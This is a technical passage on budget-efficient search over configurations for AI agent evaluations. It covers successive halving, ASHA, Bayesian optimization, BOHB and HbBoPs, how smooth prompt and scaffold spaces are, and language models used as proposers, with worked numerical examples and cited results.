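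These experiments tuned *hyperparameters*, the settings that control how a model trains. Bad settings often become apparent early in training, but the quality of an agent scaffold may take longer to judge. Hyperband draws its candidates at random, whereas BOHB, and HbBoPs for prompts, use Bayesian optimization to pick more promising ones.

### When runs last for hours

In ordinary successive halving, no configuration can advance until the whole round finishes. Suppose most agent runs take one hour but one in 20 takes eight. A round of 640 runs will almost certainly include some slow ones. Six rounds will therefore take about 48 hours even if the evaluator starts all of a round's runs at once, and nearly all the machines will be idle for most of that time.

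*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) removes the wait with the asynchronous successive halving algorithm (ASHA). Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA checks each stage, starting with the longest tests, for a configuration that it has not yet promoted and that scored in the top 1/η of those that have finished that stage. If it finds one, it starts that configuration's next, longer test. Otherwise it starts a new configuration on the shortest test.

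ASHA sometimes promotes the wrong configuration, because the best of the first few to finish may look ordinary once the others are done. About √n of the first n configurations are expected to be promoted by mistake, or 8 out of 64 and 16 out of 256, so the proportion falls as the search grows. In one experiment, where training times averaged 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 27, ASHA found a good network in under 25 minutes on 25 machines, compared with about 700 minutes on one machine. It also clearly beat the version that waits for each round to finish.

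With agents, it is safest to score a configuration only after all its tasks in a stage have finished. Srinivasan and Menzies found that attempts at the hardest software-repair tasks cost 1.69 times as much as attempts at medium ones. If the hardest tasks also take longer, the easier tasks will finish first and an early score will be too high. Under a fixed deadline, configurations with large token budgets also finish late and may never reach the longer tests.

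If the obstacle is a limit on parallel runs, a simpler change may be enough. When the last runs of a round leave some machines free, the evaluator can advance any configuration that is already certain to finish in the top half. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024) proved in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* that this version makes the same choice as running one test at a time, as long as there are enough batches. With 64 configurations, it needs at least 24 batches, so the running example could use batches of up to 160 runs.

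### TRIPLE: choosing prompts on a small budget

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied fixed-budget best-arm identification to prompt selection in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. Their system, TRIPLE, can use successive halving or a method that considers dropping a prompt after every run. In the main test, a language model wrote 30 candidate prompts for each task, and TRIPLE had 150 runs to choose among them, an average of five per prompt. Successive halving made its first cut after one run of each prompt.

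The team featured 12 of its 47 tasks, leaving out those where every prompt scored near zero or near 100%. On these 12, the prompts chosen by halving scored on average 15% higher in relative terms (equivalent to going from 40% to 46%) than those chosen by equal allocation, with both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Halving also beat a reward-maximizing bandit rule by 5% to 6%. The advantage over equal allocation shrank as the budget grew, and by 30 runs per prompt all the methods did about equally well.

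With 150 prompts and only 100 runs, plain successive halving could not try every prompt even once. One version of TRIPLE grouped prompts with similar wording, found the best group and then searched within it. The prompts it chose scored 21% higher on GPT-3.5 than those chosen by a Bayesian optimization method. Grouping works only if prompts with similar wording perform alike.

These gains come from old models that answered in a single response. More recently, *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) reported that successive halving matched equal allocation with substantially fewer runs when choosing among fine-tuned add-ons for Llama 2. Some prompt optimizers have moved away from elimination. The method in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), for example, measures how noisy a task is before the search and then gives every prompt a test of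 the same size.

### Random subsets and shortened runs

Successive halving, Hyperband and ASHA all assume that early rankings roughly match final ones. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) gives a condition that guarantees two configurations are ranked correctly. Let γ(t) be the most that any configuration's score after a test of length t can differ from its final score. Two configurations are certain to be in the right order once γ(t) is less than half the gap between their final scores. Successive halving does not require γ(t) as an input, but it can eliminate the best configuration if the early tests are too short for γ(t) to be small.

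An evaluator can spend less on a test by using fewer tasks or by cutting each run short, and the two have different effects. A random subset of tasks, each run to its normal end, gives a noisy but *unbiased* score, meaning that it is right on average, and the error shrinks as the subset grows. This holds only if the tasks are chosen at random. Luo and colleagues selected informative tasks, which improved comparisons between scaffolds, but a raw pass rate on those tasks was not comparable with a score on all 300, so they used a statistical model to convert one to the other.

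Lowering a run's time or token limit can bias its score. Suppose configuration A spends its first half hour exploring and planning. It passes 5% of tasks within 30 minutes and 40% within four hours. Configuration B starts work at once and passes 20% within 30 minutes but only 25% within four hours. In 30-minute runs, B outscores A about 76% of the time on 10 tasks and about 99.9% of the time on 100 tasks, so testing more tasks makes the wrong choice almost certain.

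If the first round uses 30-minute runs, successive halving will probably discard A permanently. Hyperband's bracket 0 runs every configuration at full length, but it tests only four, and a random draw of four from 64 has a 1 in 16 chance of including A.

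## Bayesian optimization: predicting untested configurations

Hyperband draws its candidates at random, so even if the four best configurations so far all use the same scaffold, the next draw is no more likely to include that scaffold. Bayesian optimization uses such patterns to predict the scores of untested configurations.

### The loop

Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, sets out the standard procedure:

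1. Test a few configurations, often chosen at random.
2. Fit a model to all the scores so far.
3. Use the model to rate how worthwhile it would be to test each candidate.
4. Test the candidate with the highest rating.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget is gone, then recommend the configuration with the best observed score or the best predicted one.

The model in step 2 is called the *surrogate model* because it stands in for the evaluation. The rule in step 3 is called the *acquisition function*. Rating a candidate takes almost no compute compared with running an agent, so the evaluator can rate every candidate on the list.

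A "test" here usually means a batch of runs. With 3,840 runs and 60 runs per test, the evaluator could test 64 of the original 640 combinations and use the surrogate to predict results for the other 576. Sixty-four tests is typical for the method, which Frazier says works best with fewer than 20 numerical settings and at most a few hundred tests.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. It describes each configuration's unknown true score with a bell curve, whose mean is the best guess and whose standard deviation measures the uncertainty. It also links the curves, so a high score for one configuration raises the predictions for others.

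The *kernel* is the function that sets the strength of these links. It takes the settings of two configurations and returns the covariance of their scores, which is normally larger the closer the settings are. A common choice for a single numerical setting x is

k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

Here s is the standard deviation of a score before any tests, and ℓ is the *length scale*, roughly the distance over which scores stay similar. With several settings, the formula divides the difference in each setting by that setting's length scale, squares the results, and adds them.

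Suppose the setting is how full a model's working memory may get before the scaffold shortens the history. The evaluator expects a pass rate of about 25%, give or take 10 points, and sets ℓ to 20 percentage points of memory fullness. Configuration A shortens the history at 20% full, B at 30% and C at 60%. The kernel gives the pass rates of A and B a correlation of 0.88, and those of A and C a correlation of 0.14.

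After some tests, the Gaussian process has an updated mean and variance for every configuration, tested or not. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the formulas for noisy scores. With a starting mean of m, they are

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The vector y contains the observed scores, k(x) contains the covariances between x and each tested configuration, and K contains the covariances among the tested configurations. I is the identity matrix, and τ² is the noise variance, the square of a score's standard error.

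With only one test, the matrices become single numbers. Suppose A passes 30% of 400 tasks, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The prediction for B moves 0.0088/(0.0100 + 0.0005) = 0.84 of the way from 25% to 30%, reaching 29.2%. The prediction for C moves only 0.13 of the way, to 25.6%. B's standard deviation falls from 10 points to 5.1, while C's hardly changes.

The same formula discounts lucky scores. If A had instead passed 6 of 10 tasks, with a standard error of about 15 points, its own predicted rate would be 35%, not 60%. The predicted mean is therefore a safer basis for the final recommendation than the raw score.

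### Choosing between a good guess and an uncertain one

The evaluator now has to choose between B, which has the higher predicted mean, and C, which has more uncertainty. The most widely used acquisition function is *expected improvement*. It is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the current best, with any shortfall counted as zero. If Δ is the candidate's predicted mean minus the current best, then

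EI(x) = Δ × Φ(Δ/σ) + σ × φ(Δ/σ),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that value. The formula assumes exact scores. When scores are noisy, the highest observed one may owe something to luck, so this example takes A's predicted mean of 29.8% as the current best.

| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 29.8% | Expected improvement |
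|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 29.2% | 5.1 points | 46% | 1.8 points |
| C | 25.6% | 9.9 points | 34% | 2.2 points |

The evaluator tests C because it could be much better than A, whereas B is more likely to beat A but probably only by a little. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains that expected improvement accounts for both the probability and the size of a possible gain. If C passes 38% of the 400 tasks, the predicted pass rate at a setting of 70% rises from 25% to about 36%, and the search moves toward that setting.

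Other acquisition functions can choose differently. GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues analysed, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted mean, much as UCB-E does for separate arms. It picks C if the multiple is 2 but B if it is 0.5. The *knowledge gradient* rates a test by how much it should raise the highest predicted mean among all configurations, including those not under test. Frazier reports that it does substantially better than expected improvement when scores are noisy, as pass rates always are.

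### What the theory requires

The guarantees hold only if the true scores fit the kernel. Srinivas and colleagues proved theirs for score functions that are random draws from the Gaussian process and for those with low complexity by a measure that the kernel defines. In practice, both conditions mean that nearby configurations have similar scores. If an agent fails whenever the scaffold shortens its history below 40% full and does well above that, the score jumps at 40%, and a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel will predict poorly on both sides of the jump.

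Even when the kernel is right, the guarantees weaken quickly as the number of settings grows or the function becomes rougher, because each test then gives information about a smaller share of the possible configurations. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, tightened the bounds for a popular family of kernels to match, up to logarithmic factors, the best that any method can do in the worst case. Under these bounds, halving the average regret for a fairly smooth function takes about 7 times as many tests with two settings, 64 times with ten, and about 1,000 times with twenty. For a much rougher function, it takes 64 times as many tests with only two settings.

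The evaluator must also choose the length scale and other kernel parameters, usually by estimating them from the scores. Bull (2011) proved in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* that with the standard estimates, expected improvement may never find the best point, even for a smooth function without noise. If the first few scores happen to be alike, for example, the fitted model can underestimate how much the rest vary. According to Petra (2025), in *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, the theory of expected improvement still has clear gaps when there is noise.

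Many of an evaluator's choices have no natural distance between options. A history limit of 30% lies between 20% and 60%, but scaffolds have no such order. *Bandits in Prod* (Abraham, Nguyen and Devatine, 2026) calls the assumption that nearby configurations earn similar rewards "meaningless" for categorical choices such as which model to use. Special kernels and tree-based surrogates can handle such choices, as can a simpler method that compares good configurations with bad ones.

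### BOHB: model-based proposals inside Hyperband

*BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) uses that simpler method to improve Hyperband. It keeps Hyperband's schedule of brackets and test lengths, but a model proposes most of the configurations that enter each bracket. BOHB avoids Gaussian processes because they slow down sharply as results accumulate and need special kernels for complicated sets of options.

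BOHB's model is a version of the *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE). It divides the tested configurations into a high-scoring group and the rest, then estimates how common each combination of settings is in the high-scoring group, l(x), and in the rest, g(x). BOHB then draws a random sample of candidates and proposes the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). For example, a scaffold that appears in 60% of the high scorers and 20% of the rest has a ratio of 3. Maximizing this ratio is equivalent to maximizing expected improvement.

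BOHB fits its model only to scores from the longest test length that has enough results, because scores from short and long tests are not interchangeable. With four kinds of setting (prompt, scaffold, tools and token budget), it needs seven results at that length. In the earlier Hyperband plan, with tests of 9, 27, 81 and 243 tasks, the model would start with 9-task scores, switch to 27-task scores for the second bracket, and use 81-task scores for the third. On a budget this small, only the last proposal of the final bracket could use 243-task scores.

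That does little harm when short tests are random subsets of tasks, but short time limits can mislead the model. In the earlier example of a configuration that spends its first half hour planning, BOHB would at first propose more configurations like the faster-starting alternative. To guard against this, BOHB draws a fixed fraction of its candidates at random, which guarantees that it will eventually recover from misleading short tests. But with four brackets and one candidate in ten drawn at random, it could still be up to 40 times slower than random search.

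In tests on machine-learning hyperparameters, Falkner and colleagues found that BOHB reached the best configurations orders of magnitude faster than Hyperband. Abraham and colleagues provide some evidence from language-model systems. They tuned the model, prompting and document retrieval of a question-answering system, also tested more conventional problems, and report that TPE proposals improved on random ones. They sorted configurations by an upper confidence bound, because a high average after a few runs may be luck. They aimed to earn the most reward on live requests, so their results do not directly measure the quality of a final recommendation.

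### Giving text a position

A Gaussian process can compare prompts only if each prompt has a numerical position. A language model can provide this position by converting the prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. These lists are long (768 numbers for BERT, a widely used older model), and a few dozen scores are far too few to work out which numbers matter. Two prompts with similar meanings can also perform very differently, for example if only one states the required answer format.

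In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to design a shorter list of features. Their system, ReElicit, gives the model the prompts and scores so far and has it propose a few features that might explain the differences in score, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format. The model then rates every prompt on each feature from 0 to 1. ReElicit uses a Gaussian process to pick promising ratings, and the language model writes a prompt to match them. After each batch of tests, ReElicit revises the features.

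The team proved a bound that separates the two ways this can fail. The chosen prompt falls short of the best one by at most

δ + 2BLη,

where δ is the error of the search within the features, η is the largest distance between a prompt's position and its position under ideal features, and B and L measure how sharply scores can change. A perfect search therefore cannot make up for features that miss what matters.

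With 30 tests per search, ReElicit was the best of five methods, or statistically tied with the best, on all ten question-answering and reasoning tasks. It scored 76.8% on logic expressions, compared with 71.9% for the next best method, but on school mathematics it was only 0.3 points ahead of a method that wrote prompts without using earlier scores. These scores come from the same questions that guided the search. Replacing the Gaussian process's choices with random ratings caused one of the clearest drops in performance, so the predictions helped even though they were based on only 5 to 25 scores.

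### HbBoPs: choosing among 250 prompts

*Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of these ideas on prompts. Its method, HbBoPs, uses a Gaussian process inside Hyperband. It embeds a prompt's instruction and worked examples separately, and a small neural network compresses the two embeddings into ten numbers. In this arrangement, called a *deep kernel*, the network and the kernel are trained together on the scores from the current search, so that prompts with similar scores end up close together. HbBoPs then tests the prompt with the highest expected improvement, except that one proposal in ten is random. It uses no data from earlier models, although a surrogate could.

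For each task, the team combined 5 instructions with 50 sets of worked examples to make 250 prompts. The ten tasks included science questions, school mathematics, finding antonyms and unscrambling words. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each method could make 10% of the model calls in an exhaustive test, enough to run 25 prompts on every search question. The team repeated every search 30 times and measured the chosen prompts on held-out questions. It scaled the errors so that the best of the 250 prompts scored 0 and the worst scored 1.

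| Method | How it chooses prompts | Length of tests | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | At random | Full | 0.214 |
| Plain Bayesian optimization | Gaussian process on the raw embedding | Full | 0.211 |
| MIPROv2 | TPE on the labels of instructions and example sets | Full | 0.198 |
| EASE | Neural network on the embedding | Full | 0.195 |
| BOPCA | Gaussian process on a standard compression of the embedding | Full | 0.192 |
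| HDBO | Gaussian process adjusted for many dimensions | Full | 0.185 |
| TRIPLE-SH | Successive halving of all prompts | Varied | 0.159 |
| TRIPLE-GSE | Elimination using predicted scores | Varied | 0.158 |
| HbBoPs | Deep-kernel Gaussian process inside Hyperband | Varied | 0.150 |

The differences in accuracy are modest. If accuracy ranged from 60% for the worst prompt to 80% for the best, the prompt chosen by random search would score about 75.7% and the one chosen by HbBoPs 77%. Plain Bayesian optimization barely improved on random search, as expected with 25 tests in 768 dimensions. TRIPLE-SH, which makes no predictions, beat every method that gave each prompt a full-length test. These results suggest that dropping weak prompts early helps more than predicting which prompts are strong.

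The ablations support this for small budgets. In them, the team added one component at a time and measured error on the questions used for the search.

| Change | Fall in error at half the budget | Fall in error at the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel instead of a plain Gaussian process | 11% | 38% |
| Separate embeddings for instruction and examples | 9% | 13% |
| Hyperband with random proposals instead of full-length tests with the deep kernel | 47% | 11% |
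| Deep-kernel proposals instead of random ones in Hyperband | 21% | 31% |

Other checks tested choices that arise in running any version of Hyperband. Picking the prompt with the lowest error at any test length stalled progress, because it favored prompts with lucky scores on short tests. Discarding the results of earlier rounds also substantially hurt performance. Giving all prompts the same questions helped slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Replacing BERT with two other embedding models also made no significant difference.

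HbBoPs's advantage over TRIPLE-SH depended on the budget. The table gives the median relative reduction in error on held-out questions across the ten tasks.

| Model | Quarter of the budget | Half | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.6% | 2.7% | −0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.9% | 1.6% | −0.1% |

The advantage was clear at a quarter of the budget, but at the full budget the difference in average error (0.150 against 0.159) was small and not statistically significant. TRIPLE-SH has to start by testing all 250 prompts, while HbBoPs can leave most of them untested. Schneider and colleagues suggest that, with enough calls, both methods find a prompt that is close to the best on the search questions, and that further progress on those questions does not always carry over to new ones.

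For the evaluator with 64 configurations, 3,840 runs are 15% of an exhaustive test. That is more than HbBoPs's full budget of 10%, so successive halving alone is probably good enough. For all 640 combinations, the same runs are only 1.5%, which is below the 2.5% at which prediction gave its clearest gains. Those gains came from small, older models answering short questions, and only the prompts varied. A surrogate for the 640 combinations would also have to predict how changing scaffolds and tools affects results.

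## Whether configuration spaces are smooth enough to model

Bayesian optimization relies on nearby configurations having similar scores, but scaffolds, tools and prompts have no natural distance between options. The number of configurations can also be enormous. *Evolving Excellence* (Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues, 2025) tuned a mathematics agent whose 12 prompts and more than 20 parameters allowed over 10²⁰ configurations.

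Some settings are also *conditional*, meaning that they apply only when a particular option is chosen. A retry limit, for example, needs a retry loop. If one of four scaffolds has a retry loop and the evaluator is considering four limits, a plain grid has 16 entries but only seven different configurations, because the limit does nothing in the other three scaffolds. If the surrogate treats all 16 entries as different, the evaluator may test the same configuration four times.

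### A tool that helps one scaffold and hurts another

Components can also *interact*, so that the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a debugger produces long output. In a simple loop, the output crowds out the model's earlier work. In a planning scaffold, a second copy of the model reads the output and passes on a summary. The true pass rates are:

| Scaffold | Without debugger | With debugger |
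|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 36% | 24% |
| Planning scaffold | 30% | 40% |

An *additive* surrogate gives each component a fixed effect and adds the effects up. The evaluator tests the simple loop without the debugger, then tests adding the debugger and switching to the planning scaffold separately. The debugger appears to lower the rate by 12 points and the planning scaffold by 6, so the surrogate predicts 36 − 12 − 6 = 18% for the two together. Their true rate is 40%, the best of the four configurations, but the search will probably never test them together.

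More data does not solve the problem. Even when fitted to exact scores for all four pairs, the best additive model predicts a pass rate of 35.5% for the planning scaffold without the debugger and 34.5% with it. The model ranks the pair without the debugger first because the planning scaffold has the higher average across debugger settings, and leaving the debugger out has the higher average across scaffolds. That pair's true pass rate is 30%, so choosing it gives a simple regret of 10 points.

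Adding a term for each pair of options would fix this small case. For the evaluator's 640 combinations, however, it would raise the number of values to estimate from 18 in an additive model to 121. The budget covers about 64 tests, which is too few to estimate them all without further assumptions in the surrogate.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from February 2026 directly and in three scaffolds, and found a large interaction between scaffolds and models. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives the parts to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. Across all the tests, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in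 results, so an additive model would show almost no scaffold effect. The evidence for capability searches is indirect, because the study measured safety and the interaction was with the model rather than with a tool.

### Surrogates for mixed choices

A *Hamming kernel* measures distance by counting the components in which two configurations differ. If h is that count and r is the correlation between configurations that differ in one component, the simplest version is

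k(x, x′) = s² × rʰ.

In the debugger example, suppose the starting guess is 30%, the standard deviation s is 10 points and r = 0.6. After the same three tests, a Gaussian process with this kernel predicts 24.2% for the planning scaffold with the debugger, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Two standard deviations above the prediction is 37%, just above the best score so far, 36%, so a rule that favors uncertain options would test the pair and find that it scores 40%. As r approaches 1, the prediction approaches the additive model's 18% and its standard deviation approaches zero. A surrogate that overestimates smoothness can therefore predict a low score for the best configuration with so little uncertainty that the rule never tests it.

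The kernel assumes that swapping any scaffold for any other is an equally large change. Giving each component its own r lets scaffolds matter more than token budgets, but the evaluator then has more numbers to estimate. A *conditional kernel* compares retry limits only when both configurations have a retry loop, so someone must specify which settings depend on which. *AgentSwift* (2025) organizes its search similarly, with the overall workflow on one level and the memory, tool and planning modules on another. It uses a learned model to predict how well a design will perform.

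SMAC replaces the Gaussian process with a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort the tested configurations into groups, then predicts the average score of the group a new configuration falls into. A tree can split by scaffold first and then by debugger within each scaffold, so it can represent interactions and ignore settings that do not apply. *Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) explains that SMAC measures uncertainty by the disagreement among trees and does especially well in irregular or hierarchical spaces. SMAC still needs several tests in each group, and because it predicts averages, it never predicts a score above the best one observed.

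The tree-structured Parzen estimator compares how common each option is among high and low scorers, so it can handle categorical and conditional settings without a distance measure. Its simplest form models each setting separately and so misses interactions. In the debugger example, the two best pairs contain each scaffold once and each debugger setting once, and so do the two worst. Each option is therefore equally common among high and low scorers, and the method ranks all four pairs equally. Versions that model combinations of settings avoid this problem but need more data.

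MIPROv2, one of the prompt optimizers in the HbBoPs comparison, applies this estimator to instruction labels, so a score for instruction 3 provides no information about instruction 4, even if the two are nearly identical. The method therefore doesn't rely on similar texts performing alike, but it has to test each instruction to estimate how well it performs.

Methods that use learned embeddings, such as HbBoPs, assume that prompts close together in embedding space score alike. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) reports that this tended to hold on one reasoning task, although slight changes sometimes caused large shifts. Simple features such as prompt length and the number of worked examples are a poor substitute for embeddings. In *Diverse Prompts* (2025), such features correlated only weakly with performance, at most about 0.24 in size, and the direction varied by task.

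### How much small changes matter

The best-known evidence of roughness comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style of prompts, leaving the meaning intact. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Formats that worked well for one model often did not for another. A text embedding would place most of these formats close together, so a smooth surrogate would predict nearly equal scores. Their search tool, FormatSpread, treats each format as a separate arm.

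Those models are now very old. Newer studies still find sensitivity to format, but partly for reasons an evaluator can fix. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five kinds of output instruction on seven tasks, using 140,000 responses from four models. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy came from whether the scoring program could read the answer. Repairing the scoring program would remove that part of the difference without any search. Gringras found that switching questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved the February 2026 models' scores by about 5 to 20 points, including a 9-point drop on a general knowledge test. The two formats also used different scoring methods, which may account for some of the gap.

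Better models may reduce the problem, but it is unclear by how much. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which sensitivity fell with capability but did not disappear. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which variation across prompts rose slightly from the 7-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the Epoch AI test described earlier, changing the prompt and temperature changed the results no more than repeating the run did.

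*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) measures roughness directly, by how the correlation between scores changes as prompts become less similar. The prompts told a small Llama 3.2 model to find errors in statements. One set contained all 1,024 combinations of ten phrases, each present or absent. The correlation declined smoothly with distance, as a surrogate needs, but nearly all the prompts scored about 0.5, so there was little to gain from searching. The other set contained 1,000 prompts chosen to be as different as possible. Their scores ranged from near zero to above 0.6, and the correlation peaked at intermediate distances, so a prompt's closest neighbors were poor predictors of its score. A space can therefore look smooth because the candidates are too alike to include anything much better.

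Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, studied prompts written during searches on three tasks, one of which, AppWorld, tests agents that operate everyday apps. They measured the distance between embeddings on a scale where 0 means that two texts point in the same direction. These are the fitted correlations between scores, leaving out measurement noise:

| Task | Prompts | Correlation at distance 0.1 | At distance 0.3 |
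|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labeling financial terms | 96 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

For the labeling task, knowing one prompt's exact score roughly halves the uncertainty about the score of another prompt at distance 0.1. For the other two tasks, it reduces the uncertainty by less than a fifth. All of these prompts had ranked among the best two at some stage of a search, so the figures apply near good prompts and may not hold for the whole space.

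There is less evidence about scaffolds. The closest evidence comes from searches in which language models write and revise programs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, mapped such searches on six algorithm-design tasks with six models and found many separate peaks. A search that accepts only small improvements can get stuck on a low peak.

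### A check the evaluator can run

An evaluator can measure roughness before relying on a surrogate. Suppose the evaluator tests 64 configurations drawn at random from the 640, with 60 runs each on the same tasks. These form 2,016 pairs. On average, about 54 pairs differ in one component, 325 in two, 842 in three and 795 in all four. The check has three steps:

1. For each number of changes h, compute γ(h), half the average squared difference between the two scores in a pair.
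2. Compute V, the variance of all 64 scores, and τ², the part of it that comes from noise. At a 30% pass rate, 60 runs give a noise variance of about 35 squared points.
3. Estimate the correlation after h changes as

ρ(h) = 1 − (γ(h) − τ²)/(V − τ²).

A result of 1 means the true scores are the same, and 0 means they are no more alike than those of an average pair. If V is 135 and γ(1) is 75, ρ(1) = 1 − 40/100 = 0.6. If γ(2) is 115, ρ(2) is 0.2. Zhu and colleagues used squared differences for a related reason. Prompts that follow the same strategy form a cluster, and average scores differ between clusters. The usual correlation formula assumes a single average, so it can wrongly give negative values.

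An untested configuration has 17 neighbors that differ from it in one component, and the evaluator will have tested fewer than two of them on average. If neighbors' scores have a correlation of 0.6, knowing one neighbor's exact score reduces the uncertainty about the untested configuration's score by 20%. If the correlation is 0.2, the reduction is only 2%, and the evaluator should use successive halving without a surrogate.

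The check's estimate will be unreliable if the true scores vary by only about 3 points, because V will then be about 44 and mostly noise. An average over pairs also reveals almost nothing about a single configuration that does far better than its neighbors, which may be the one that matters most for safety. Only about ten pairs will differ in the scaffold alone, too few to show whether scaffolds are rougher than the other components. A larger collection would help with this shortage. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) assembled 28,568 scored workflows for 26 reasoning tasks, although none used tools.

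### Language models as proposers

A language model can propose configurations without any measure of distance between them. It reads earlier results, sometimes with transcripts of failed runs, and writes the next configuration to test. It can also avoid combinations that make no sense, such as browser instructions for an agent without a browser. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of methods for designing agent workflows, warns that search quickly becomes too expensive when most candidates are invalid.

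In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose configurations for several machine-learning tasks. Each round, an agent studied logs and errors, suggested a change and kept it only if the validation score improved. The results below are scores on held-out data, with the approximate number of configurations tested in brackets.

| Task | Random search | Statistical optimizer | Agent, mean of 3 searches |
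|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 85.5% (30) | SMAC: 84.0% (30) | 85.2% (8) |
| Fine-tuning a small language model | 92.1% (20) | TPE: 92.2% (20) | 92.4% (9) |
| Predicting income (0 to 1 scale) | 0.9299 (50) | CMA-ES: 0.9317 (50) | 0.9314 (13) |

CMA-ES is an evolutionary method for numerical settings. Li notes that scores less than about half a point apart are not statistically distinguishable, so the agent matched random search on quality. It needed far fewer tests to do so. On the image task, 60% of random search's configurations and 33% of SMAC's failed completely, while none of the agent's did. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the agent.

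The agent's knowledge of sensible settings also narrowed its search. On the income task, CMA-ES found an unusual configuration that no version of the agent tried. Letting the agent accept occasional setbacks did not help, and neither did having three agents search in different places. Capability evaluators should be wary of this because a determined misuser may eventually find an unconventional configuration too.

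Language models are less reliable at predicting scores than at proposing configurations. Rychert and colleagues repeated tests of LLAMBO, which uses a language model for both, with Llama 3.1 70B in place of GPT-3.5. The tests involved tuning conventional machine-learning models on small datasets. LLAMBO's opening suggestions beat random and evenly spaced ones, and its later proposals beat those of the Parzen estimator. But SMAC predicted scores more accurately than LLAMBO, whose predictions were overconfident, and Gaussian processes gave the best estimates of uncertainty. Smaller language models often gave unstable or invalid predictions.

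*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a language-model agent, Sara, a Gaussian process surrogate. Sara can request predictions, check how accurate the surrogate has been, and accept or override its suggestions. The paper compares Sara with evenly spread points (Sobol), a standard Bayesian optimizer (Ax), LLAMBO, and Centaur, which gives a language model the internal state of CMA-ES. The table gives the median simple regret over ten searches. Lower is better, and each row has its own scale.

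| Problem | Description given | Sobol | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function, 10 settings | No | 19.3 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| Artificial function with a constraint | No | 2.28 | 0.012 | 3.02 | – | 0.004 |
| Tuning a neural network | Yes | 12.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Simulated chemical reaction | Yes | 80.7 | 7.4 | 38.8 | 66.9 | 0.3 |

LLAMBO sometimes did worse than evenly spread points when it had no description of the problem. Given a description, it started well but often stalled, while Sara used the surrogate to keep improving. The settings in these problems were well defined and mostly numerical. Engineers usually improve a scaffold by changing code, and Brunzema and colleagues say their system does not yet cover searches over such changes.

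Brookes and colleagues tested Artemis, a commercial product from TurinTech AI, on complete agents. Several of the team work for the company. Artemis uses language models to rewrite and combine components, and can use Bayesian optimization to choose among combinations. On 300 school-mathematics problems, the score of an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 59% to 81%. A competitive-programming agent's score rose from 66% to 75%, but the gain was not statistically significant and the optimization took 411 hours. For a third agent, Artemis cut token use by 39%, while accuracy fell from 82% to 76%. The team compared the results only with each agent's starting configuration, and some of the original prompts were vague, so a few dozen random rewrites might have worked equally well.

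### A fair comparison with random search

Random search is a fair baseline when it has the same candidates and the same budget as the method under test. If the candidates come from a fixed list, random search should draw configurations from that list at random. If a language model proposes them, the same model should write the same number of candidates without seeing any scores. Otherwise, gains from a model that writes better candidates could be mistaken for gains from the search method.

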